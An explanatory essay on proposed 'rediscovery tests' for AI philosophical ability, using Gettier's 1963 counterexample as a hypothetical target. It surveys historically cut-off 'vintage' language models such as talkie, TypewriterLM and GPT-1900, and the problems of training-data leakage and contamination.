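# Testing AI philosophical ability by withholding past advances from training

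## What is a rediscovery test, and why propose one for philosophy?

A rediscovery test checks whether an AI model can independently reach a known intellectual advance that its developers kept out of its training. Researchers have proposed such tests mainly for physics. In the best-known version, a model with only the knowledge available in 1911 has to find general relativity. The same design could in principle measure how well AI systems do philosophy, where nobody has a reliable way to check new answers.

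A tester could ask a language model trained only on text written before 1963 whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge. Many philosophers of the time would have said yes, or something close to it. On their view, knowing that it is raining means believing it, having good reason to believe it, and being right. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper that changed most of their minds. In one of Gettier's cases, a job applicant named Smith has strong evidence that a rival will get the job and that the rival has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Then Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was well supported, but it was true by luck, and few people want to call it knowledge.

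If the 1962 model came up with a case like Gettier's, that would be some evidence that it can do philosophy as well as repeat it. A present-day model can also produce Gettier's case, but this is evidence of very little, because it was trained on many discussions of the case.

### Cutoffs and contamination

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text supplied by its developers. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of argument. Later stages of training turn it into something that answers questions. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans points out that the first stage trains a model only to imitate text, not to say true things or propose scientific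 laws.

The cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to enter the training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which depends on what the model actually learned from each part of its data. Evans calls a model with a deliberately historical cutoff a vintage model. The cutoff could be 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD, though the early dates are much harder to manage.

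A test is contaminated when its answer, or text that gives the answer away, is in the model's training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes a vintage model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, calls contamination a persistent problem that makes people overestimate what language models can do. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu describe the same problem in financial forecasting, where nobody can tell whether a model that "predicts" events from before its cutoff is forecasting or remembering. Similarly, a modern model would produce a fluent counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief whether or not it had real philosophical ability.

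Deleting Gettier's paper from a modern training set would not help much. Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, argues that an important scientific discovery spreads throughout the written record, along with the facts and technologies that depend on it, so no general training set can be free of it. The argument applies at least as strongly to Gettier, because philosophers wrote replies to his paper, then replies to those replies, then textbooks. In principle, a cutoff by date removes both the paper and the later writing about it. In practice, some later knowledge still gets into the training set, which testers call leakage. For example, talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936.

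A cheaper approach is to keep the model as it is and disguise the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without their technical vocabulary, to test whether models derive the solutions or recite them. This makes recall harder, but the answer is still in the training data, so a model that succeeds may have recalled it, which a clean vintage model could not have done.

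### The parts of a test

Any rediscovery test has five parts, whatever the field.

| Part | What it is | In the 1962 case |
|---|---|---|
| Target advance | The argument, theorem, distinction or problem that the model should find | A counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief |
| Withheld corpus | The text that developers keep out of training | Everything written from 1963 on |
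| Prompt | What the tester tells the model | A question about knowledge |
| Rubric | A list, fixed before the test, of what an answer must contain to earn each level of credit | A belief that is true and justified, a reason why it falls short of knowledge, and the conclusion that the definition fails |
| Comparison model | A similar model that has read the answer | A model of the same design, trained on present-day text |

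*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes four of the five and describes the procedure in detail. Anyone who proposes a target has to supply a dataset with a justified cutoff date, a set of problems the dataset leaves unsolved, limits on time and computing power, and a benchmark for success. A committee reviews the training procedure and reveals the target only after the developers have specified their system. During the run, a separate team answers the system's requests for experimental results if people of the period could have done the experiments. The run ends when the system concludes that it has succeeded, persists with a wrong answer or gives up.

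Under the proposal, a hint is any information in the prompt that narrows the search for the target advance. To avoid hints, historians of science would reconstruct the questions that the discoverers were asking before they knew what they would find, and the prompt would not even reveal that a specific answer exists. By that standard, the question about justified true belief is badly worded, because it is nearly the title of Gettier's paper and suggests that something is missing from the definition. "What is knowledge?" would be fairer but much harder to answer.

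Some of these requirements don't apply when the test is about philosophy. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that its questions are addressed by reasoning and need no experiments. Testers would therefore rarely have to decide which measurements a laboratory of the period could have made. Scoring would be harder, though. Benrimoh and colleagues limit themselves to physics and mathematics because an answer reached by a different route in those fields should still be formally equivalent to the original. Epistemology has no such formal equivalence. If the 1962 model told a story about a forged banknote, it might share no sentence with Gettier, and a human reader would have to decide whether it made the same point.

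Levine and colleagues built a comparison model for talkie, a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on text from the present-day web. In a philosophy test, the twin would help interpret the vintage model's failures. If the vintage model fails and the twin, whose training text includes discussions of Gettier, cannot set out the argument either, models of that size are probably too weak for the test to be informative about discovery. If the twin can set out the argument, the vintage model's failure is more informative, though scanning errors in the old text could also have contributed to it.

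### Why anyone wants to measure this

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, has pressed hardest for attention to AI's philosophical competence. This is the ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method of checking answers. Dai came to the subject through puzzles about probability, such as what you should believe if someone might copy you or erase your memory, and then through decision theory. By Dai's account, people made some progress on both but solved neither completely. That led Dai to metaphilosophy, the study of what people are doing when they do philosophy and why it ever works.

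In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asks why almost nobody else in AI safety works on metaphilosophy. Besides extinction, Dai worries that an AI system could be "aligned" in some narrow technical sense and still leave people in a dystopia, if nobody has made sure that the combined civilisation of humans and AIs is safe in a broader sense.

A second essay, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), explains why Dai expects philosophy to be hard to train for. Image generators of the time were notorious for drawing hands with six fingers. Dai sees some of the same causes in philosophy, where good text is scarce, a lot of unhelpful text is called philosophy, and the subject makes up a small share of the training data. Philosophy is also slow to produce good examples of and hard to judge, whereas developers can easily take more pictures of hands and anyone can spot a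 sixth finger. In the discussion below the essay, Dai asks for benchmarks that developers could not easily game. Dai also warns that people would start to trust AI systems that seem to improve at philosophy without really doing so.

Dai's earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) suggests that philosophy may be how humans handle situations unlike any they have met before, where machine-learning systems extrapolate more or less at random. That description of machine learning fit the systems of 2019 better than it fits current ones. But if philosophy is even partly the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, a rediscovery test suits it well, because the answer is deliberately left out of the training text.

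Forethought, a research organisation, asked Dai in an interview whether philosophy really lags behind other AI abilities, and the question is still open. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), notes that in May 2026 AI overturned a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. The evidence on philosophy is little more than impressions. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates, which sounds plausible but isn't based on any measurement.

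Some people doubt that the problem exists. One reader who replied to Dai's 2023 essay suspects that there is no correct way to do philosophy, and thinks that people get less confused by building things and institutions than by long chains of abstract reasoning. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out a different objection. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from each other. If so, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The essay concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right. Someone replying to it asks why, if Williamson is correct, philosophy has nothing remotely like the logic and set theory of mathematics, or the at least imperfect formal account that science has of how to learn from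 evidence.

This disagreement affects how useful a philosophy test would be. On Williamson's view, a model that rediscovered relativity would have given good evidence of its philosophical potential, so a separate test would add little. On Dai's view, success in physics would not settle whether the model had that potential. Testers could get some evidence on this by giving one vintage model a scientific target and a philosophical target from the same decade, although it is hard to see how they would match the two for difficulty.

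### Answers that people have already judged

An argument that makes rediscovery attractive for philosophy in particular comes from Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, which applies it to AI for forecasting and science. Developers need "gold standard" examples of good reasoning to train or evaluate a system that reasons well, and the talk gives three ways to get them. Living people can rate the system's answers. An algorithm can compute whether an answer is right, as a program with the rules of a board game can compute who won. Or developers can use historical data and compare the system's output with what people went on to write.

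Algorithms can check almost nothing in philosophy. No program can determine whether an argument about knowledge is correct, for example. When a philosophical advance is a theorem, a computer can check the proof, but not whether the axioms capture what philosophers were asking about. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay on the website of the research group AI Impacts, proposes to start by formalising the mental procedures behind philosophical reasoning, which suggests that a general checker is still far off.

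Human raters disagree, sometimes about what philosophy even is. A reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* says that an analytic philosopher would call an answer in the style of Jacques Derrida bad philosophy, that a committed phenomenologist would say the same of an analytic answer, and that neither has an argument that would persuade the other. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that people can recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves, and gives the moral philosopher Derek Parfit as an example. That seems right about Parfit, whose readers have had decades with his work, but it would be a stretch to assume the same of a new argument that a rater has an hour to assess.

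Philosophy has plenty of history to draw on. Using it still relies on human judgement, since somebody had to decide that Gettier's paper was good. But the people who decided had years to think about it, and many had a professional interest in finding a flaw. They also reached their verdict before any AI system could have influenced it. A persuasive model might still fool a grader about whether its answer matches the target, but it cannot change the earlier judgement that the target was worth finding.

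A rediscovery test can only check for advances that people have already made. The 1962 model might raise a different good objection to the definition, one that no philosopher has thought of, and it would get no credit under a rubric that listed only Gettier's. For physics, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests building artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether AI can invent simple theories of them. Whoever builds such a world knows its laws and can check the AI's theories against them. Philosophers can't use this method, because nobody can build a world with a known, hidden answer to the question of what knowledge is.

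### Where the proposal came from

Rediscovery tests for language models are recent, and few involve philosophy. In 2024, Yin proposed seven tasks, including inferring that the planets orbit the sun from positions in the night sky, finding laws of motion inside the video game Minecraft, recovering Maxwell's equations from a simulator, and inventing an efficient sorting algorithm. The AI agent may not train on human knowledge, and gets only data, a simulator and some mathematical tools. This protects against contamination about as thoroughly as possible, but it also rules out philosophy, because philosophers work from what other people have said and written.

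In a talk, Evans keeps human writing in the training data but limits it by date. The transcript is undated but treats 2024 as the present, so the talk dates from roughly the same time as Yin's paper. Evans imagines a model with a 1989 cutoff reinventing the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics, and a model with a 1600 cutoff that was never trained on Newton's laws or probability theory. Evans mentions philosophy only once, in passing, alongside science. Evans also suggests measuring how surprising a later text is to a vintage model, which would give some information even when the model could not have written the text.

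Benrimoh and colleagues followed in January 2025, using special relativity as their worked example. They acknowledge that other sciences, the arts and commerce have had comparable breakthroughs, but leave those for later because equivalence would be harder to show. They do not list philosophy. In *AI Like It's 1930*, Bilder (June 2025) proposed a model with a 1930 cutoff, and barred its users from including any later information, terminology or ideas in their prompts. The targets are scientific breakthroughs, inventions, and movements in art and music. Bilder wrote the few-paragraph post out of scepticism, after reading another "messianic sermon" about AI accelerating science.

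Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the version that became popular. Zhang reports that at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it rediscovers general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. He regards this as a test of general AI. Several teams have since tried versions of it with vintage models.

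Of these writings, *Introducing talkie* probably comes closest to a philosophical target. One of its pictures shows Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, alongside patents for a helicopter and for xerography, as the sort of advance a 1930 model might try to reach. Turing's paper is mathematics, but its central step is an analysis of what it means to compute something, which many philosophers would consider partly philosophical. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a rediscovery test specifically for philosophy, or results from testing a date-limited model on a philosophical advance. The published attempts are all in science, invention and programming.

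## How can an advance be kept out of a model's training?

Nobody can yet test Gettier's question on a model trained only on text up to 1962, because no suitable model exists. Its developers would have to keep Gettier's three-page argument out of the training data while leaving in enough text for the model to reason well. The most reliable method is to train a new model only on old text, but this is expensive for a model large enough to be useful. Several other methods are cheaper, but most of them leave the later knowledge in the model and only try to keep it out of the model's answers.

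### Training from scratch on dated text

Developers who use this method start from an untrained network and give it only documents from before the cutoff. If the dates are right, no later material has to be removed from the model or suppressed. A hobbyist can afford to do this with a small model. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a model with 340 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on English text from before 1900, for about $80. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes training three models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, for about $104 in total, on one rented graphics card.

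Models this small can write period prose, but no one would expect them to overturn a theory of knowledge. mhla's *GPT-1905* describes a larger model, trained on text that ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so it includes Max Planck's early work but not relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents another larger model, TypewriterLM, and talkie is larger still.

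| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model by Kocur | 1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion | Mostly periodicals, four fifths of the text from one Polish library |
| GPT-1905, by mhla | Before 1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion | Books and newspapers |
| TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | Almost all from Harvard Library's books |
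| talkie, by Levine and colleagues | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | Books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans estimates that a state-of-the-art model of the time might cost upwards of $200 million to train and need 50 trillion words. Finding enough old text is probably harder than finding the money. Kocur applies a rule of thumb that developers get the most out of their computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is talkie's ratio. A much larger vintage model would therefore need much more old text, and the supply is finite.

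Evans suggests enlarging the supply of old text with synthetic data, meaning text that a language model generates for training. The model would paraphrase and rearrange real documents while keeping their content. A modern model would do this best, but it might include something it learned from later text. Evans therefore proposes that developers train a weak model on clean text from before 1900, use it to generate variations, and train a better 1900 model on the enlarged collection. This should help a model learn what is in the old books, but it can't add a philosophical debate that the books lack, and the weak model may garble the subtler arguments.

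The shortage hurts talkie's performance on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues found that talkie gets 49.8% right, compared with 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about an eighth of the parameters. Part of the problem is the test's modern English. When they rewrote suitable questions in the style of the 1800s, GPT-2 XL fell to 41.2% and talkie stayed at about 52%. Still, neither of talkie's scores suggests that it is ready to do philosophy.

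### Forking, date labels and deletion

Evans also proposes training in date order, which would spread the cost over several models. Developers train on text from oldest to newest, save a copy of the model at the cutoff, and then continue training in two branches. They train one branch again on the text from before the cutoff, and it becomes the vintage model. They train the other on later text, and it could serve as a comparison model because it had the same training up to the cutoff. Evans expects both to be slightly worse than models trained in the usual way, because the kind of text changes as training proceeds.

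Economists already use something similar. *ChronoGPT* is a series of models, saved yearly from 1999 to 2024, that researchers built so that financial forecasts could not draw on information from the future. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds training in following instructions. A philosophy tester could use a series like this to check whether an argument becomes easy for the models only after the year it was published. But if a misdated document is in the training data before a fork, every later branch will have been trained on it.

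A cheaper variant keeps all the text and labels each document with its date. A user then asks the model to answer as of a given year, such as 1962. Evans calls this a compartmentalised model and doesn't count it as truly vintage, since later knowledge may affect its answers for earlier dates. Everything the model learned from people who had read Gettier is still in the same parameters, and the date in the prompt only makes that knowledge less likely to appear in an answer.

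Forecasters have tried to enforce such a boundary on ordinary models. *TEMPO* (2026) compares prompting with a date, supplying search results from before that date, checking and regenerating answers, and training the model further to respect the date. It scores each method by the fraction of claims in an answer that cite information from after the cutoff. This measure is reasonable for forecasts about companies or elections, but it would miss a leaked philosophical argument such as Gettier's, because his story about a man with ten coins in his pocket cites no dated information.

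Developers could instead delete one subject and keep the rest of a modern training set. The model would still have trillions of tokens to learn from, and testers would know that a failure was not due to bad scans or missing science. Developers who filter the text before training have to pay for a whole new model. They could avoid that cost by trying to make a finished model forget the subject, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, doubt that "machine forgetting" would be any easier than training from scratch when the target is a whole social context instead of a single fact. A philosophical debate seems closer to a social context than to a single fact.

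### Asking a modern model to play a past thinker

The easiest method is to tell a current model that the year is 1962 and ask for the views of a philosopher of the time. Underwood and colleagues tested how well this works for prose from 1905 to 1914. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a paragraph from a book of the period, told it the date, and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. For comparison, they trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. A separate model, trained to date passages by their style, then estimated the year of each continuation.

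The guesses for GPT-1914 clustered in the early twentieth century, as they did for real passages, while those for GPT-4o clustered in the twenty-first. The team compared the distribution of guesses for each model with that for the real passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.006 for GPT-1914. For GPT-4o, it was 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help.

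Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, worked much better. After about two thousand passages from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.002, but the automatic judge was easy to fool. The team therefore picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on these, leaving out the questions they would test it on. Expert readers then saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and tried to pick the one that came from the period. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. The fine-tuning cost $29.50, compared with an estimated $1,440 for GPT-1914. The team tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may need a model trained on period text from the start.

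Models have since become better at imitating the writing of the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 866 questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the style of the right date. It scored 71.4 for writing passages that suit their social context, a measure on which real period text averages about 90. The team found that current models exaggerate period features, using "thee" and "thou" too often and making women implausibly pious.

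Even a perfect imitation of a 1962 philosopher is no use for a rediscovery test if the model was trained on Gettier's 1963 paper. Some answers in the 2025 study even said that something was not yet known in 1914, which a model could hardly write without having learned it. Models with less later text in their training also write less well. On the *Chronologic* writing tasks, talkie scored 32.9 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4.

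### talkie in detail

Levine and colleagues stopped talkie's text at the end of 1930 because the US public domain ends there. They used mainly English text because checking old sources requires knowing them well, and English is their native language. They trained the modern twin on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The twin does better on standard tests, especially of knowledge. About half of that gap disappears when the team leaves out questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

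The team suspects that much of the remaining gap comes from poor transcription. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page of talkie's training text was transcribed by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a scanned image into text. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, OCR turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

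For philosophy, text in the wrong order may be a worse problem than misspelled words. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand and found few wrong characters in eleven of them. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had interleaved two columns, or had cut off a clause and continued from elsewhere. An argument with its steps out of order is much harder to recover than a damaged word, which a reader can guess from the words around it. A model trained on many such disordered pages gets fewer good examples of how one step follows from another.

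After its initial training, talkie could only continue text, so Levine and colleagues taught it to hold a conversation. They first trained it on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and similar old books. Next, they had talkie answer various prompts and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

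The resulting model often answers as if it were living decades before 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that he asked 100 copies of it what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. One answer named Buchanan as the American president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen attributes part of talkie's late-Victorian manner to the etiquette books. In a rediscovery test, talkie might therefore approach a question from the 1930s with the assumptions of the 1860s, even though it has read much better material.

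Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, roughly at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September they still described the release as a hope in their announcement, and it does not seem to have happened by early December. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

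### How later knowledge gets in

The most obvious way for an advance to get into the training data is under a wrong date. Luo and colleagues filtered Harvard's scanned books by the main date in the catalogue, which for a journal or series can be the year it began. A serial on American mineral resources that started in 1882 apparently brought in a volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia, and TypewriterLM can date that event to 1918. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. The same mistake would ruin a test on Gettier. His paper appeared in *Analysis*, a journal founded in 1933, so a filter that dated journals by their first issue would let it in.

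Levine and colleagues tried to catch misdated documents with a classifier that looks for telltale short sequences of words, but it missed some. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some of its training text must date from the mid-1940s or later. This matters for Turing's 1936 paper, one of the team's examples of a possible target, because documents that mention the United Nations could also mention computing machines. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, mhla also acknowledges that the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a separate model trained without it.

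A correctly dated old work can also contain newer writing. Editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. Translations can be a bigger problem. After training, Kocur checked the catalogue of one literary source and found 90 texts that were certainly too late, including eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, because the catalogue classified works by the period of the original. Philosophers read a great deal in translation, and a recent English version of Plato may borrow distinctions from recent epistemology in its text as well as its notes.

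Modern knowledge can also enter the training data through transcription. Newer systems for reading scans contain language models and make fewer errors than traditional OCR, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. To avoid this, the researchers are building their own system from historical material.

Later stages of training can reintroduce modern influences that were carefully kept out of the first. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using an AI judge inevitably pushes talkie towards modern habits. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles. They hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges. In philosophy, a modern judge could affect the model's methods as well as its style. A judge trained on sixty years of epistemology might prefer answers that look for counterexamples, and the vintage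 model could learn to do so from the judge's choices without ever seeing a counterexample to the definition of knowledge.

Filtering the conversational data helps less than one might hope. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a small modern model to keep only "timeless" examples, which mention no real people, real events or specific dates. Gettier's story of Smith and the ten coins would pass this filter. Luo and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which every word in a training answer, apart from a short list of common function words, must appear in the pre-1913 passage the answer comes from. This rule should keep out most modern content, but it also limits the model to answers that somebody more or less wrote before 1913. Claude Opus wrote the questions for their smaller set, and people then checked them for later knowledge.

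Even when every text is dated correctly, a collection bears what Evans calls "a shadow of the future", because libraries are more likely to preserve, reprint and scan the forerunners of a successful idea than books that led nowhere. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. The man has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is. Hardly anyone treated this as a refutation of a theory of knowledge until after Gettier. A collection assembled today might well include the passage several times, in reprints and anthologies, and a 1962 cutoff would not remove the 1948 original.

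### Checking for leaks

One way to look for leakage is to measure surprisal, which is how improbable a text is under the model. A text with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits. Dividing by the text's length in bytes allows comparisons between texts of different lengths and between models that split words into tokens differently. If a model has a real cutoff, texts about events after that date should have higher surprisal per byte than texts about earlier events.

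Levine and colleagues tried this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Surprisal rose after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. For talkie, average surprisal rose from 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.61 after it, while a modern comparison model's average stayed fairly flat from decade to decade. This shows that most of the later text is absent from talkie's training data, but an average over hundreds of events would barely change if the model had read one stray volume about one of them.

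A more direct test is to ask a model about each event by name. Luo and colleagues put 1,744 such questions to several vintage models. Under their strict standard, an answer counted if it gave the right year and some correct detail that the question hadn't revealed. The conversational version of talkie answered 34.5% of the questions about events before its cutoff and 0.0% of those about events after it. But the same model had correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in a previous run, and its developers report that it has information about the United Nations, so the 0.0% score doesn't rule out leakage. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model of nineteenth-century London English, also answered none of the questions about later events, but it couldn't answer any about its own period either, so its score isn't evidence that its training data was clean.

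Both probes depend on what the testers think to ask. Wars, treaties and laws are easy to list, but a model could fail every question about them and still have been trained on a philosophy article published after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values could leak in too, and that these are hard to detect because someone has to elicit them and then judge the answers. A tester could measure a probe's sensitivity by adding a few later philosophy papers to a small model's training text and checking whether the probe detects them.

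Searching the training text itself is better where possible. Luo and colleagues could trace two leaks to particular volumes because they had the collection, which they have released. In late May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offered three models but no dataset, so outsiders could question talkie but not inspect its training text. A search can still miss later text. Kocur counted documents containing words such as "hitler", which appeared in 331 documents before cleaning and none afterwards. Kocur then read samples from the places where the rules were weakest and found a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920 that had passed every automatic check. Kocur acknowledges that later text gets through if it contains no modern words or late dates.

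### Ideas without names

A lot of philosophy can be stated without new terms, which makes it hard to find with a keyword search. Physicists who discovered new particles had to name them, so a search for "neutron" finds most of what a model with a 1930 cutoff should not have read about neutrons. Gettier's argument about knowledge and belief relies on a story about a job and some coins, and anyone can retell it without mentioning him or using a technical term. It could appear in a detective novel, a sermon or a law lecture about a witness who was right by accident.

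*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes the problem in forecasting, where a model can learn an outcome from later documents that bear on it, even if the question never appears in the training data. In philosophy, those documents would include everyday writing by people who had absorbed the idea years earlier and forgotten where they got it.

This is why deletion by subject looks unpromising. Suppose developers wanted to remove decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, from a modern training set. They could delete every document that mentions Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take a second box of money when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. But the same reasoning appears, under other names or none, in discussions of promises, deterrence, predestination, voting and whether it is worth being someone who keeps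 their word. A person or model would have to recognise every paraphrase. A filter broad enough to catch them all would probably also remove much of what people have written about choice and probability, which the model being trained needs in order to rediscover anything.

With a cutoff by date, developers don't have to recognise the idea. They only have to know when each document was written, which is hard but requires no philosophical judgement. They also have less room for error in philosophy than in physics. A leaked paragraph about general relativity might reveal that gravity bends light and still leave the model most of the theory to work out, whereas a leaked paragraph about Smith and the coins would contain the whole advance. A leak may not always matter, because models often fail to retain what they have read only once. talkie could answer only about a third of the questions on well-known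 events from before its cutoff, many of which it had presumably read about repeatedly. But nobody knows how many times a model must read a short argument to learn it, and the number may fall as models get larger.

### Early and late cutoffs

An early cutoff makes it easier to separate old text from new, since spelling, vocabulary and printing have all changed. The text is also out of copyright, so developers can publish it for others to inspect. But there is less of it, and the scans are worse. An early cutoff may also exclude work that the discoverer was responding to. Gettier, for example, was replying to definitions of knowledge that A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had published in 1956 and 1957. A model with talkie's cutoff would have to formulate a clear definition before refuting it, which is a different and probably harder task.

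Placing the cutoff just before the advance, as mhla did with Einstein, keeps nearly all the prerequisites in the training data, but a document misdated by a year or two can then reveal the answer. Moving the cutoff back five years would give some protection against small dating errors, though not against a journal whose catalogue date is off by decades. In Gettier's case, a cutoff much earlier than 1957 would also exclude part of the debate he was answering.

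Text from the years before a very late cutoff is plentiful, and most of it was digital from the start. Evans argues that even for 1990, 1950 or 1900 we have much of the best material, and that most of what is missing is casual writing of the kind people now post on Reddit. Philosophy probably suffers less from that loss than most subjects, since philosophers publish their arguments in books and journals, but getting permission to use these is difficult. Recent web pages are also a problem, because their owners revise them without changing the date at the top. ChronoGPT's developers used historical snapshots of the web, which preserve each page as it was at the time.

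A late cutoff seems the better choice for philosophy if the target allows it. A model that lacks the prerequisites will fail whatever its ability, and checking can't fix that. Leaks could make a success meaningless, but testers can at least search for them.

Training text from the middle of the twentieth century is hard to obtain because much of it is still under copyright, like later text, and almost none of it was digital when it appeared, like earlier text. *Institutional Books* (2026), which analyses Harvard's scanned collection, shows a sharp drop in available volumes at the edge of the public domain in the 1930s. US copyright on a book from 1962 can last until the end of 2057. Gettier's paper and Newcomb's problem, which reached print in 1969, both fall in this period. The closest existing model to one with a 1962 cutoff may be in StoriesLM, a family of models with cutoffs from 1900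 to 1963. Each has 110 million parameters, was trained on American newspapers, and is designed to analyse text rather than write it.

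## What have rediscovery tests found so far?

All the results so far come from outside philosophy. Vintage models have managed only small steps, such as writing a one-line computer program. Ordinary modern models do much better on research problems newer than their training data, although most of those problems are routine compared with what Einstein or Gettier did.

### Vintage models

Michael Hla has probably come closest to running the test that Hassabis described. Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, uses a model trained on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version with 3.3 billion parameters, which Hla trained on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on more physics, then on example answers to physics questions. In the last stage, the model attempted a set of problems, and training made its higher-scoring answers more likely.

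The problems describe observations that the physics of the time could not explain. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, no matter how bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. Other problems concern radioactive decay and the light that hot bodies give off. In each case, the model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails.

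Hla reports a physics score of 0.58 for this version and says that a later one does better. The score is hard to interpret without a scale, and it is probably a little too high because Hla kept the copy of the model that scored highest on the evaluation.

The design gives the model a lot of help. A physicist in 1900 who saw a strange measurement did not know whether the theory or the apparatus was at fault, but Hla's model learns to assume that the theory is wrong. Benrimoh and colleagues would count that as a hint. The scoring could also provide a hint if it favoured answers that resemble later physics, because training would then push the model towards later physics even though it had never read any. A 1962 model would get similar help if its developers rewarded it for finding fault with definitions of knowledge.

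*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises the more general objection that people who build rediscovery tests know what they are looking for, and may put some of that knowledge into the code or the data without noticing. Hla could pick problems that had turned out to matter, whereas physicists in 1900 had to choose among many open problems, only some of which led to important discoveries.

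The choice of notation can also give away part of the answer. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that rediscovers Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and several conservation laws. It stores symbolic concepts in a formal language designed for physics. This is an achievement in mechanics, but whoever designs such a language has already decided roughly what a law looks like. Nobody has a comparable language in which a program could search for theories of knowledge.

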